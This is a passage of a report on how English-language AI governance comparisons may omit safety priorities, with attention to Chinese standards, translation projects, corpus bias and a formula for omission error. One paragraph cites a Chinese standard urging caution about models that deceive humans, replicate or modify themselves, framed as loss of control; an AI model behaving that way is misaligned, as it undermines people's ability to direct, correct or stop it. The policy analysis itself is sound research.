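# AI safety priorities missing from English-language governance comparisons

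## How AI governance comparisons are made

AI governance comparisons are studies, indexes and databases that set the AI laws, policies or stated concerns of several countries or organisations side by side. Governments use them to learn what other governments require of AI developers and what they worry about, and researchers use them to explain the differences. Many rely on documents written in English or already translated into it. They may therefore omit or understate a concern about AI safety (the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems) if a government or scientific body has recorded it only in another language.

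*Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) compares how the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and China manage the risks of AI. Al-Maamari gives each a leading concern: civil liberties for the EU and the US, innovation led by individual sectors for the UK, and social stability for China. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, are good evidence for the last of these. They require that generated content follow the "Core Socialist Values" and not disrupt economic or social order. Al-Maamari cites the rules through China Law Translate, a website that publishes English versions of Chinese laws, and all 110 entries in the paper's reference list are in English. Al-Maamari warns that translations from Chinese may lose legal or cultural nuance.

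Social stability plainly matters to Chinese regulators, but this picture of China may leave out other priorities. For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) searched for Chinese statements in Chinese, which Durgin reads fluently. They quote a 2024 standard, not cited by Al-Maamari, from TC260, the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards. Under the standard, providers of generative AI should treat with caution any model able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. English-speaking researchers would classify this concern as loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

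Al-Maamari may still be right. The standard also lists content that incites subversion of the state among the main risks, and one sentence in a technical document is weak evidence of what a government cares about most. Al-Maamari also aimed to study high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis and facial recognition, where self-replicating models hardly come up. A reader who has only the paper cannot tell whether its summary is accurate, accurate only for those uses, or missing something important.

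### Types of comparison and their users

Academic comparisons like Al-Maamari's usually examine a modest number of documents to answer one question. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), for instance, covers jurisdictions including Brazil, India and Kenya, and checks their definitions of general-purpose AI against six features, such as large scale and the ability to perform many tasks.

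Policy databases are larger and are not designed to answer a single question. AGORA, a collection of AI laws, regulations and standards, comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a Policy Navigator that covers more than 80 countries.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes several indexes that turn evidence about countries into scores. The Global Index on Responsible AI scores 135 countries and jurisdictions on 38 indicators, which include evidence on implementation and civil society's role. The Government AI Readiness Index rates 195 governments on their ability to use AI for public benefit. A high readiness score therefore reveals little about which dangers a government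 fears, though readers can easily mistake the ranking for a judgment of a country's whole approach to AI.

Some diplomatic decisions draw on these comparisons. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compares 44 American and Chinese documents to suggest subjects for talks. It rates agreement on each risk as strong, moderate or weak, then analyses only the areas of strong or moderate agreement. This suits the paper's purpose, but it makes omissions from the dataset more serious. If the Chinese documents that discuss a risk are missing, agreement on that risk looks weak and it is excluded from the suggested subjects.

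In the summer of 2023, British officials and experts debated whether to invite China to the first global AI safety summit. Brian Tse, founder of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, recalled the debate in a 2024 Carnegie Council podcast. Tse said that Chinese specialists followed the EU's AI Act and OpenAI's safety work daily, while their foreign counterparts often knew very little about work in China. Concordia AI publicly argued for inviting China and wrote an English-language survey of Chinese AI safety to narrow that gap. China attended and signed the summit's declaration, though Tse does not claim that the survey caused this.

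*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting of officials and experts who wanted maps of AI rules that would show a company when compliance with one framework largely satisfies another. Governments also build comparison tools. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) presents one from the Japan AI Safety Institute that compares policy documents two at a time.

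### From documents to findings

For any type of comparison, researchers collect documents, translate them where necessary, read them, and sort their passages into categories. Each stage uses only the material kept from the previous one.

A governance comparison draws on a collected set of documents, called its corpus. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for AGORA, human screeners go through official sources such as Congress.gov, the website for US federal legislation, and keep documents that address AI "directly and substantively". That rule excludes older, general laws, such as civil rights statutes, even where they bind AI developers. The screeners try to gather every US federal law and regulation on AI since 2020 but collect other countries' documents ad hoc, so the database leans towards the United States. Search terms also affect which documents a corpus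 includes. Wasil and Durgin began with the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (通用人工智能) and added others as they went, including those for "existential risk" and "alignment". An English-only search would have found only statements that had already been translated.

The easiest way to compare documents written in other languages is to use existing English translations, as Semitsu and colleagues did with South Korea's AI law. Wasil and Durgin used existing translations where they found them, and Durgin translated the rest. A translator's choice of words can matter. For example, the Chinese *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", as *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) explains. Researchers can also analyse the original text. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the US, the EU and China, used software to split Chinese sentences into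 words, with a custom dictionary of more than 200 policy terms. The dictionary keeps compounds such as *quanyi* ("rights/interests") whole, and the researchers treat them as equivalent to English terms. This method still requires someone to judge which terms match, but whoever writes the dictionary does so instead of a translator.

People used to do all the reading for these comparisons. At AGORA they still read each document in full, and a language model drafts only the summaries. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* makes more use of a model, which classifies more than 1,000 AGORA documents by the risks they cover. The team chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by the American company Anthropic, after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*.

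In the Japanese tool, one model lists the safety activities it finds in each document and assigns them to 15 categories. A second model summarises what each document contains under every category, compares the two summaries and scores their similarity from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical). If either document has nothing in a category, the score is automatically 0. A zero can therefore mean that the first model missed a relevant passage, not only that the government never wrote one. Semitsu and colleagues had five models do the second step, but all five used the same list from the first model, so their agreement could not reveal anything missing from it.

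Researchers sort the contents of documents using a coding scheme, which is a list of categories. AGORA's scheme has 77 codes, with those for risks adapted from a framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The 15 Japanese categories come from two international agreements, the Hiroshima AI Process and the Seoul Declaration. A concern that nobody foresaw when a scheme was written has to go into the nearest available category or into none. The results also depend on the instructions given to annotators. AGORA's annotators consider only operative text, the parts of a document with practical effect, and leave out explanatory preambles. This is reasonable for a database of legal duties, but it can omit evidence of what a government fears, since a preamble is a natural place to explain why a law exists.

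These stages can also carry gaps from one comparison into the next. The MIT map takes its documents from AGORA, so every gap in AGORA's corpus becomes a gap in the map, however accurate the model is. In the notes to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Subdomain* chart, the researchers warn against treating its patterns as representative of AI governance worldwide. But the chart also lets users break down the results by jurisdiction, and some may well do so without reading the notes.

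### How a priority goes missing

A risk or aim is a priority for a government or group if that body ranks it high in its own documents or statements. A priority is missing from a comparison that omits it or ranks it clearly lower than the body does. Both definitions depend on rank, which is harder to establish than mention. The TC260 sentence shows that Chinese standard-setters have thought about self-replicating models. A researcher would need further evidence to show that they rank the danger high, such as repetition across documents, a statement from senior leaders, or a binding duty.

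Comparisons miss some priorities because nobody published them. Officials may discuss a danger only behind closed doors, or workers may share a fear that no union has written down. Translation can't recover these concerns, so researchers would have to interview people or infer them from what the government or union does.

In other cases the document is public but the researchers did not collect it, and a wider search would have found it. They may have searched in the wrong language, or searched for laws when the concern appears in a standard. If loss of control is a priority for Chinese regulators, Al-Maamari's paper is an example, because the TC260 standard was public a year before the paper.

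Researchers can also have the right document but misread or misfile it. A translator picks the narrower of two meanings, a model misses a paragraph, or an annotator chooses a category that hides the point. In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, "governance failure" ranked among the most covered risks, but the researchers told readers to disregard that result because the model had not interpreted the category accurately enough. The remedy for such errors is to reread the passage, preferably in the original language.

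Prabhakar and colleagues build part of this distinction into their scoring. An evaluator may mark a provision "absent" only after a defined search finds nothing. If the evaluator cannot access the document, or cannot reliably assess text in its language, they mark the item "not scorable", leave it out of the average, and report what share of items received a score. This prevents an unread document from being counted as a missing policy. It offers less protection against misreading, because a misclassified passage gets an ordinary score with no sign that it is doubtful.

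### Three groups at risk

China publishes a great deal on AI governance, much of it outside the laws that foreign researchers look for first. Tse described several layers: binding regulations, technical standards, a system of ethics review, third-party certification, and local policies that may later become national ones. Standards begin as voluntary, but regulators cite them so often that they can become requirements. A corpus of only national laws would miss most of this material. For China, researchers are most likely to go wrong by failing to collect a document or by misreading it.

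The Global South comprises the countries of Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and developing Asia and the Pacific, though this report treats China separately. Researchers may find fewer binding texts to collect from its governments. For India and Kenya, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* lists a strategy, not a law, as the highest-ranking type of document. The content of the documents may also not fit the categories used to compare them. India's 2018 national strategy, as Prabhakar and colleagues summarise it, stresses inclusive growth, and its priority areas include health care, agriculture and education. A coding scheme designed around frontier risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable models, has no obvious place for the fear of being left without such benefits.

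Many comparisons exclude non-state actors, such as companies, scientific networks, unions and civil society organisations, by design. Prabhakar and colleagues count only official instruments, and the Emerging Technology Observatory still lists major corporate commitments among the material it plans to add. Scientists publish joint statements, but these have limits too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that its contributors drafted it in English and came from only some parts of the world.

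### The rival explanation

Power, secrecy or a lack of documents may explain these gaps more than language does, and each explanation has some support.

Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe said that civil society and small organisations find it hard to take part in the processes of ISO, the international standards body. They also said that European standards may become a worldwide benchmark, although organisations outside the EU have little influence over them. The concerns of people excluded in these ways may be left out even if they write perfect English.

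Even a complete multilingual collection of public documents would omit what governments do not disclose. Wasil and Durgin used only public statements and say they cannot report what policymakers discuss in private. Tse noted that little public information had emerged on how China's ethics review system would work in practice.

Finally, a comparison may find little because there is little to find. The MIT researchers acknowledged that thin coverage of a risk in their own map may reflect a general lack of attention to it. If so, researchers looking for hidden priorities may treat stray sentences as national positions, and the TC260 passage could be an example.

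These causes can work together with language, since institutions with money and influence help decide which documents get translated. But if language is the main obstacle, adding original-language documents and people who can read them should reveal new priorities, and few priorities should be missing for bodies that publish in English. If the sceptic is right, that extra work should reveal little, and the gaps should be about as wide for India and Kenya, which publish national policy in English, as for countries that do not.

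## Which countries and languages are included

The document collections used in AI governance comparisons vary greatly in size, but most of their documents come from North America and Europe, and very few come from Africa and South America. Researchers read most of the texts in English. How much this distorts a comparison depends on how many documents it leaves out and how much they differ from the ones it includes.

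### Early reviews of ethics guidelines

The early comparisons dealt with ethics guidelines, mostly voluntary statements about how people should build and use AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gathered 84 of them, published up to April 2019, to find out whether governments, companies and other bodies agreed on principles. Transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy were each mentioned in more than half of the documents. American organisations had issued 20 of the documents and British ones 14. African and South American countries appeared only as members of international organisations, and none of the listed issuers was Chinese.

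Jobin and colleagues' search method helps to explain this. They accepted documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek. They found 27 documents through four web pages that listed guidelines, 28 through Google searches for six English phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", and 17 by following references in the documents they already had. They added 12 more as they kept watching for new ones. An Italian guideline was eligible, but searching in English is a poor way to find one. Following references probably has the same weakness, since people tend to cite what they can read. Jobin and colleagues acknowledged that a language bias may have skewed the collection towards English. Their list includes four Japanese documents, but at least one of these is an unofficial translation, so Japan's representation depends partly on translation.

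*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024), a later review more than twice as large, compared 200 documents from 37 countries. The team, based mainly in Brazil, looked for documents in the languages its members could read: English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish. The United States supplied 58 documents, the United Kingdom 24 and Germany 20. South America, Africa and Oceania together supplied less than 4.5%, and India supplied one document.

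China had 11 documents, all available in one of the team's five languages. Academic institutions issued five, more than any other type of Chinese body. That may reflect who led the Chinese debate, or which Chinese bodies published in English. Chinese material also existed before Jobin and colleagues stopped collecting. Corrêa and colleagues note that a smaller review by Fjeld and colleagues had drawn on a 2018 Chinese white paper about AI standards.

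Corrêa and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that poorly represented countries are ignoring AI ethics. They think lively discussions exist that they could not see, because of language or for other reasons. They cite research which found that 17 of the African Union's 55 member states had data protection and privacy laws, and that Mauritius had published an AI strategy. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they added that they had missed discussions in other media, such as academic papers, because they focused on published guidelines.

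Their review also offers a rough test of whether language explains Latin America's absence, because the team could read the region's two main languages. The team found seven Latin American documents, three of them Brazilian, whereas Jobin and colleagues had found none from any South American country. Seven out of 200 is still only 3.5%, which suggests that language was not the whole problem. But the test is weak, because the search terms the team reports are all English, and the larger of the two lists it started from, kept by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, had no Latin American documents. The region may have published little, or the team may have looked in the wrong places.

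Roche, Wall and Lewis (2022), in *Ethics and diversity in artificial intelligence policies, strategies and initiatives*, started from a list of links kept by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states. The list covered 55 countries and 15 languages, including Mandarin Chinese and Indonesian. When a document was not in English, they looked for an official translation and used an unofficial one if they found none. They collected 463 documents and read all but six in English. The United States, the United Kingdom and Germany still supplied 32% of the collection, and the EU, the Council of Europe and the United Nations another 27%.

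Roche and colleagues then searched the documents for 11 groups of terms connected with the Global South, such as "developing countries", "Africa" and "sustainable development". A third of the documents contained none of them, and only 5.4% used "Global South" or a closely related phrase. They concluded that voices from these regions were largely absent.

The country figures support that conclusion better than the word counts do. A Kenyan document on farming could express a Kenyan priority without using the phrase "Global South", and a British company could mention sustainability without consulting anyone outside Britain. Roche and colleagues also argue that their collection represents the wider literature, partly because earlier reviews had found the same imbalance. However, these collections are not fully independent. Roche and colleagues' previous study reused the 84 documents from Jobin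 and colleagues, and later researchers often begin with earlier lists, so a document that the first compilers missed can easily be left out again.

All three reviews are out of date. Jobin and colleagues stopped collecting documents in 2019 and Roche and colleagues in 2021, and nearly two-thirds of the documents in Corrêa and colleagues' review date from 2017 to 2019. The reviews predate ChatGPT and most of the rules that governments have since written for generative AI. They also contain little about frontier risk. Corrêa and colleagues judged that about 2% of their documents dealt mainly with long-term dangers, such as superintelligent systems or systems whose goals conflict with human values, though about half raised some longer-term concern alongside present-day problems. These figures are not a sound basis for describing what governments worry about in 2026.

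### Newer collections

More recent collections include laws and national strategies as well as ethical principles. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (Ford, Rane and Leavy, 2026) assembles 242 documents from 68 jurisdictions for a system that answers users' questions about AI rules. Most of the collection is in English, and 47 documents are in their original language. The table shows where the documents come from, with the average for each jurisdiction calculated from the paper's figures.

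| Region | Jurisdictions | Documents | Documents per jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 4 | 95 | 23.8 |
| Asia | 17 | 67 | 3.9 |
| Europe | 23 | 48 | 2.1 |
| Africa | 11 | 13 | 1.2 |
| International bodies | 7 | 10 | 1.4 |
| South America | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Oceania | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

Africa is better represented here than in the ethics reviews, with 11 African jurisdictions included in their own right. But coverage of each jurisdiction is thin, and 45 of the 68 have only one document. Ford and colleagues say they aimed for geographic balance but were limited by the formal documents available. They also consider a single document normal because, in their view, most countries need only one or two main texts on AI.

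Relying on a single text is reasonable for a lawyer who wants to find the main statute, but it may leave out much of what worries a government. Language is not always the obstacle. India publishes its national AI strategy in English, but when the researchers asked their system to compare it with Egypt's, the system found only brief mentions of India's.

AGORA, the American collection of AI laws and standards, is more heavily concentrated on one country, the United States. When it opened in July 2024, 140 of its 168 fully annotated documents were US federal laws or regulations, or parts of them. In *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, Arnold, Schiff and colleagues wrote that the collection "currently focuses on English-language documents". They attributed this to limited staff time and money, and said they hoped to add more languages if they found partners and funding.

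AGORA's current documentation has no formal language rule. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, the next priorities include American state laws and Chinese central government documents. The American share has probably fallen since 2024, but it remains large. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used 684 US federal documents from a collection of just over 1,000. The large American share isn't a problem for that study, which covers only US federal policy, but it matters much more for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's map, which uses the whole collection.

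AGORA's way of counting adds to the imbalance. AGORA includes bills that have not passed, and Congress produces a great many. Its staff also split large American laws that cover many subjects, such as the annual defence authorisation act, and enter each part about AI separately. One American defence law can therefore count as several documents, compared with one for a foreign law devoted entirely to AI. A chart of how many documents mention a risk partly reflects how Congress packages its legislation.

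The OECD's policy database covers many more countries, but its selection is harder to assess. Arnold and colleagues list it among earlier collections that, in their view, tend not to explain how they find documents or why they include some and not others. Ford and colleagues note that it provides a catalogue and high-level summaries but does not let users query the documents themselves. AGORA's screeners also use it to find candidate documents, so the two collections may share some gaps.

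Small comparisons can handle languages more carefully. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* records the exact wording of legal definitions in the original language beside an English version, so readers can check the translation. This is a lot of work even for twenty jurisdictions and a narrow question, and doing the same for every passage in AGORA would take far more staff.

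### How much an omission distorts a result

Knowing which documents a corpus includes is not enough to tell how wrong its findings are. If the omitted documents express the same concerns as the included ones, leaving them out affects only the precision of the findings.

A short calculation makes this exact. Suppose that a corpus leaves out a share *w* of all the relevant documents. A priority appears in a share *p* of the documents that the corpus includes and in a share *q* of those it omits. The true share across all documents is then the weighted average of the two:

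(1 − *w*)*p* + *wq*

A researcher who has only the corpus will report *p*. The error is the difference between the reported share and the true one:

*p* − [(1 − *w*)*p* + *wq*] = *w*(*p* − *q*)

Suppose a corpus omits 40% of documents, and a priority appears in 60% of the included documents and 20% of the omitted ones. Here *w* = 0.4, *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.2, so the error is 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.16, or 16 percentage points. The researcher reports that 60% of documents share the priority when the true figure is 44%.

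A corpus understates a concern when the omitted documents mention it more often than the included ones, which is how a priority goes missing. Suppose again that a corpus omits 40% of documents, but this time a danger appears in 10% of the included documents and 40% of the omitted ones. The researcher will report 10%, less than half the true share of 22%.

Errors of this size can also change a ranking. In the first example, a second priority that appeared in half of the included documents and half of the omitted ones would rank second in the corpus, with 50% against 60%, but first across all documents, with 50% against 44%. Because priorities depend on rank, a wrong order may mislead a reader more than a wrong percentage.

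Collecting more documents does not necessarily reduce the error. The true share is fixed, so if a team doubles its corpus by adding English documents that mention a priority exactly as often as the old ones, it will report the same *p* with the same error. The larger corpus could also make the team more confident in that result.

In practice, nobody knows *w* for AI policy. Roche and colleagues point out that no official, authoritative database of AI documents exists, so there is no full list to compare a corpus with. Researchers can still put limits on the true share if they guess how much they have missed. In the first example, if they knew nothing about *q*, they could say only that the true share lies between 36% (if none of the omitted documents mention the priority) and 76% (if all do). That range is too wide to be of much use, so they need some evidence about how much the missing documents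 differ from the included ones.

The ethics reviews offer a little evidence of how priorities differ by region. Ienca and Vayena, two members of the original team, extended the 2019 review for the Council of Europe in *AI Ethics Guidelines* (2020). They examined 116 documents and compared those from the Council's member countries with those from elsewhere. The members' documents put more emphasis on solidarity and trust, and referred less often to dignity and to beneficence, the principle that AI should do good. Privacy, justice and fairness varied least between regions. Omitting a region would therefore probably distort a finding about solidarity more than one about privacy.

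This evidence has two weaknesses. A document counted as covering a theme if it matched a single keyword, which doesn't show that the theme was a priority. Ienca and Vayena also included only documents in the seven European languages they spoke, even when the documents came from outside Europe. This excluded documents that exist only in Korean or Arabic, which may differ either more or less than the ones they included.

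Corrêa and colleagues found that North America and Europe had the same five leading principles. In Asia, beneficence and avoiding harm (74% of documents) narrowly replaced accountability (70%) in the top five. Silva (2025), in *Decoding Global AI Governance*, compared regulations from more than 60 countries and found that many closely resembled EU rules, but that African documents contained what Silva calls "decolonial dissent". Regional differences therefore seem small for some principles and larger for others. None of these studies measured the documents it failed to collect.

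### Lessons from medicine and ecology

Researchers in other fields have tested the effect of searching only in English. They take a review that includes studies in several languages, remove the non-English ones, and see whether the review's conclusion changes.

In medicine, leaving out non-English studies usually doesn't change the conclusions. Morrison and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of English-Language Restriction on Systematic Review-Based Meta-Analyses*, gathered the studies that had tested this on randomised trials. None had found a major difference in the estimated effects of treatments. They concluded that there was no evidence of systematic bias in conventional medicine, but wanted more research on particular medical fields. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2020), in *Excluding Non-English Publications from Evidence-Syntheses Did Not Change Conclusions*, tested 59 reviews by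 Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, and found that the conclusions held up without the non-English publications.

Ecologists have found larger effects. In *Ignoring Non-English-Language Studies May Bias Ecological Meta-Analyses*, Konno and colleagues (2020) looked at four analyses that had pooled results from English and Japanese studies. In two of the four, the Japanese studies gave significantly different results. Leaving out the Japanese studies changed the overall average considerably and could reverse its direction. Konno and colleagues acknowledge that four analyses are a small sample.

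In *Tapping into Non-English-Language Science for the Conservation of Global Biodiversity*, Amano and colleagues (2021) screened about 420,000 papers in 16 languages for evidence on whether conservation measures work. They found 1,234 relevant studies in languages other than English, alongside 4,412 in English. Adding the non-English studies expanded the geographical area covered by evidence by 12% to 25% and the number of species covered by 5% to 32%, though these studies tended to use weaker designs.

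The formula explains the contrast. It works for averages as well as shares, with *p* as the average result of the included studies and *q* as the average result of the omitted ones. Based on the studies that Amano and colleagues found, an English-only search in conservation research would miss about 22% of the relevant work. A medical search could miss just as much and still get the right answer if *p* and *q* were nearly equal. They often are, because a drug usually has much the same effect whether its trial is reported in English or German. But ecologists who write in Japanese often study Japanese species and habitats, and Konno and colleagues think that differences in species and ecosystems help explain their results. When a study's language is connected with its subject in this way, excluding that language also excludes part of the subject.

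AI policy resembles ecology more than medicine because governments usually write in their own languages about their own institutions, industries and fears. An English-only search may remove nearly everything from one country and nothing from another. Comparing countries therefore requires a separate estimate of *w* for each one, since a low average across the whole corpus can hide large gaps. If the search misses 80% of one country's documents and none of another's, an apparent difference between the two may come entirely from the search.

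The medical case still applies to some themes. Governments copy one another, and Silva's finding about EU influence suggests that many national rules share a common source. Privacy and fairness appear so widely in AI guidelines that a researcher could probably leave out several languages and still correctly conclude that most countries mention them. Leaving out languages is more likely to hide concerns that arise from local conditions, or that one government has written about and others have not yet copied.

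The comparison with ecology does not settle the argument about causes either. English is an official language in Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and South Africa, yet Jobin and colleagues, who searched in English, found no documents from any African country. Those governments may not yet have published guidelines in 2019, or the lists and search engines may have ranked their guidelines too low. Adding more languages would not have closed that gap in either case, though it could have helped with China, which had documents in Chinese that the reviewers could not read.

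Researchers could estimate how much language matters without translating everything. In the first example above, they could read a random sample of 100 omitted documents in the original languages. If 20 of them mentioned the priority, the estimate of *q* would be 20%, give or take about 8 percentage points. Because the omitted documents make up 40% of the total, the corrected result would be uncertain by only about 3 points. Drawing the sample is harder because it requires a list of the documents that the English search missed, so someone has to search in the other languages first.

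## Translation of Chinese policy documents into English

English-speaking researchers who study Chinese AI policy rely on a few small translation projects for much of their search for documents. Researchers who use these translations also adopt the editors' selection of documents and their wording. They can miss a Chinese priority because nobody chose to translate the document, or because the translation came out after they had finished their work. They can also place a priority in a different category because of how its name was translated.

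### Who chooses the texts

ChinAI is a newsletter in which Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, publishes translations of Chinese writing on AI. Readers vote on what he translates next, and those who can afford it pay a voluntary subscription. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* describes one vote, in which a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, easily beat "The People who Resist AI", an article Ding had hoped would win. Ding translated the first half of a slide version of the report and asked for volunteers to help with the full text. Voting favours subjects that subscribers already follow, and in this case it left the article about opponents of AI untranslated, at least for the time being.

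DigiChina, at Stanford University, has covered Chinese technology policy since 2017. It names the Ford Foundation as its major funder, and it also received $250,000 from the Ethics + Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, which argued that international discussions of Chinese AI policy often took place without access to primary sources. In an interview for Hendrix's *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan* (2025), DigiChina's editor, Graham Webster, said that the project at first mostly translated policy documents, such as new laws on cybersecurity and data, but that translation had become a little less important in recent years. The newest items on its homepage are mostly analysis. A corpus of its translations will therefore probably cover laws from a few years ago better than recent ones.

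CSET, the Georgetown centre behind AGORA, translates Chinese standards, white papers and official guidelines. Etcetera Language Group, a translation company, produced CSET's English versions of the generative AI standards, and Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, edited them. Murphy worked for the CIA for 14 years, according to CSET's staff profile, and is the sole author of a glossary of more than 15,000 Chinese terms. The glossary keeps CSET's wording consistent, but one person's judgement about a word therefore recurs across the whole collection.

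Outsiders can request a translation from CSET through an online form. CSET translates for free for the US government, academic institutions and nonprofits, and it may decline requests or prioritize some over others. Foreign governments are not on that list, so American interests probably have more influence on what CSET translates.

Interpret: China is a translation archive at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. CSIS launched it in February 2022 with funding from the Ford Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, and Carnegie supports it now. Its staff choose documents with help from subject experts. The selection criteria include the author's standing, how widely others cite the document, and whether it gives the official line or a new argument that might affect policy. Staff also look for documents that Chinese authors intend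 as signals to readers at home or abroad. Most of the advisory board members come from American universities and think tanks, and the board includes two retired US intelligence officials.

These criteria suit readers who want to know where Chinese policy is heading, but are less suited to finding every risk that Chinese officials have written about. In *Chinese Assessments of AI* (April 2024), Arcesati and Creemers commented on four newly translated texts, none of them a regulation or standard: an academic article on ChatGPT and national security, a white paper on AI-generated content, a deputy minister's remarks on brain-computer technology, and an account of a cabinet meeting on rural development.

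*The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation* (2026) compares 335 of the archive's translations with the Chinese originals. It finds that the archive presents China mostly in terms of geopolitical competition and economic development, and attributes this slant more to how the archive selects and presents texts than to mistranslation. The study covers a single archive with texts on many subjects, so it does not measure what happens to AI safety documents. But if the finding holds for them too, checking every translated sentence against the original would not ensure a representative corpus.

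Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, keeps databases of Chinese governance documents, technical safety papers and more than 40 safety evaluations. The section on expert opinion in its *AI Safety in China* (2025) covers people who have expressed concern about frontier risks, and acknowledges that other experts hold different views. The review can show whether such concern exists in China, but using it to estimate how common the concern is would give too high a figure.

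Other projects have looser rules for choosing texts. The editor of one calls its process "fairly informal" in City Journal's *Parsing China* and says it usually starts with a topic of interest.

The online index *China AI Policy*, from the group zh-ai-community, lists 40 official Chinese documents from 2017 to October 2026, with an English summary wherever no translation exists. Researchers could use such a list to find documents missing from their own corpus. However, the index omits two documents central to Chinese policy on AI safety: the July 2024 resolution in which Communist Party leaders called for oversight of AI, and the national standard on generative AI that took effect in November 2025.

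### How long translation takes

In 2019, Ding described a "language asymmetry" between Chinese and English readers. Chinese media translated and analysed big AI news from Western outlets within a day or two, whether a breakthrough at DeepMind or OpenAI or an opinion piece by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Ding attributed this speed to fierce competition among China's technology media. Little Chinese material reached English readers as quickly.

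CSET gives the dates of each Chinese text and its translation, so the delay between them is easy to calculate. The table covers seven texts on AI standards. Its dates come from CSET (2025) and from the translations of the first draft and the final standard on generative AI.

| Document | Chinese text public | CSET translation | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI requirements, first draft | 11 October 2023 | 8 November 2023 | 28 |
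| Generative AI requirements, technical document | 29 February 2024 | 4 April 2024 | 35 |
| Generative AI requirements, draft national standard | 17 May 2024 | 5 December 2024 | 202 |
| Generative AI requirements, final national standard | 30 June 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 332 |
| Guidelines for developing AI standards | 2 July 2024 | 1 October 2025 | 456 |
| Draft standard on data labelling | 3 April 2024 | 28 October 2025 | 573 |
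| Draft standard on training data | 3 April 2024 | 7 November 2025 | 583 |

The median delay is 332 days, or about eleven months. CSET (2023) lists the same dates for seven earlier white papers on the AI industry, whose median delay is only 71 days. One of those, published in 2018 before CSET existed, was not translated for more than two years. Fourteen documents are too few to show that CSET treats safety standards as less urgent. Both medians also understate the typical delay, because they exclude documents that nobody has translated yet.

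The final generative AI standard took effect on 1 November 2025, almost seven months before CSET's translation. Before that translation, CSET offered only earlier versions in English. *China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues, 2025) warns that an early draft translated by CSET differed from the final standard. It also lists English analyses of the drafts from newsletters such as ChinaTalk and Geopolitechs, so an attentive reader could have learned roughly what the standard would require. But a researcher assembling official texts in English would have had to use an out-of-date version, leave the standard out or translate it themselves.

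Ding's observation about what Chinese specialists read still seems right. The CAICT report cites a German research centre's paper on attacks against language models, an international list of security flaws and Stanford University's AI Index. The report, published in 2025, also discusses hacking tools that spread on the code-sharing site GitHub in September of that year. That implies a lag of months at most, though it does not show whether news still arrives within a day or two.

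Chinese policy documents now seem to reach English faster when they are intended for foreign readers. China's foreign ministry released a global action plan on AI on 26 July 2025, and Hendrix published the interview with Webster about it eight days later. The standards committee TC260 issued its 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework in both Chinese and English, and Fudan University has an English-language journal, *Global AI Innovative Governance* (2026). The standards in the table are for Chinese companies, and regulators use them to assess new models, but their English versions can take more than a year. Comparing them with news is a little unfair, because standards are longer and have to be translated more precisely.

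### Documents that are hard to obtain

Part of the translation delay comes from late publication in China. CSET reports that China's standards body now often waits months before publishing the full text of new generative AI safety standards. The body issued the final generative AI standard on 25 April 2025 but did not upload it until 30 June. It also completed the standards on data labelling and training data that April, but in December 2025 CSET still had not found a public copy of either and could offer only translations of the 2024 drafts.

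The obstacle for these two standards is secrecy, so more translators or researchers who read Chinese would not help. The drafts are a reasonable substitute if the researcher labels them as drafts.

Some Chinese websites block foreign visitors. *Marxism Research Network*, a project that translates articles from an official Chinese academic site, can download them only from within mainland China or with a Chinese IP address. That site covers Marxist theory, not AI, and CSET has been able to link to the generative AI standards on TC260's website. CSET also archives its Chinese sources, so researchers can still read them if the originals disappear.

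Restrictions on contact may matter more. The editor who spoke to City Journal said that Chinese officials no longer grant interviews and that even visas are hard to get. Foreign researchers therefore depend more on published documents and their translators.

### One word for safety and security

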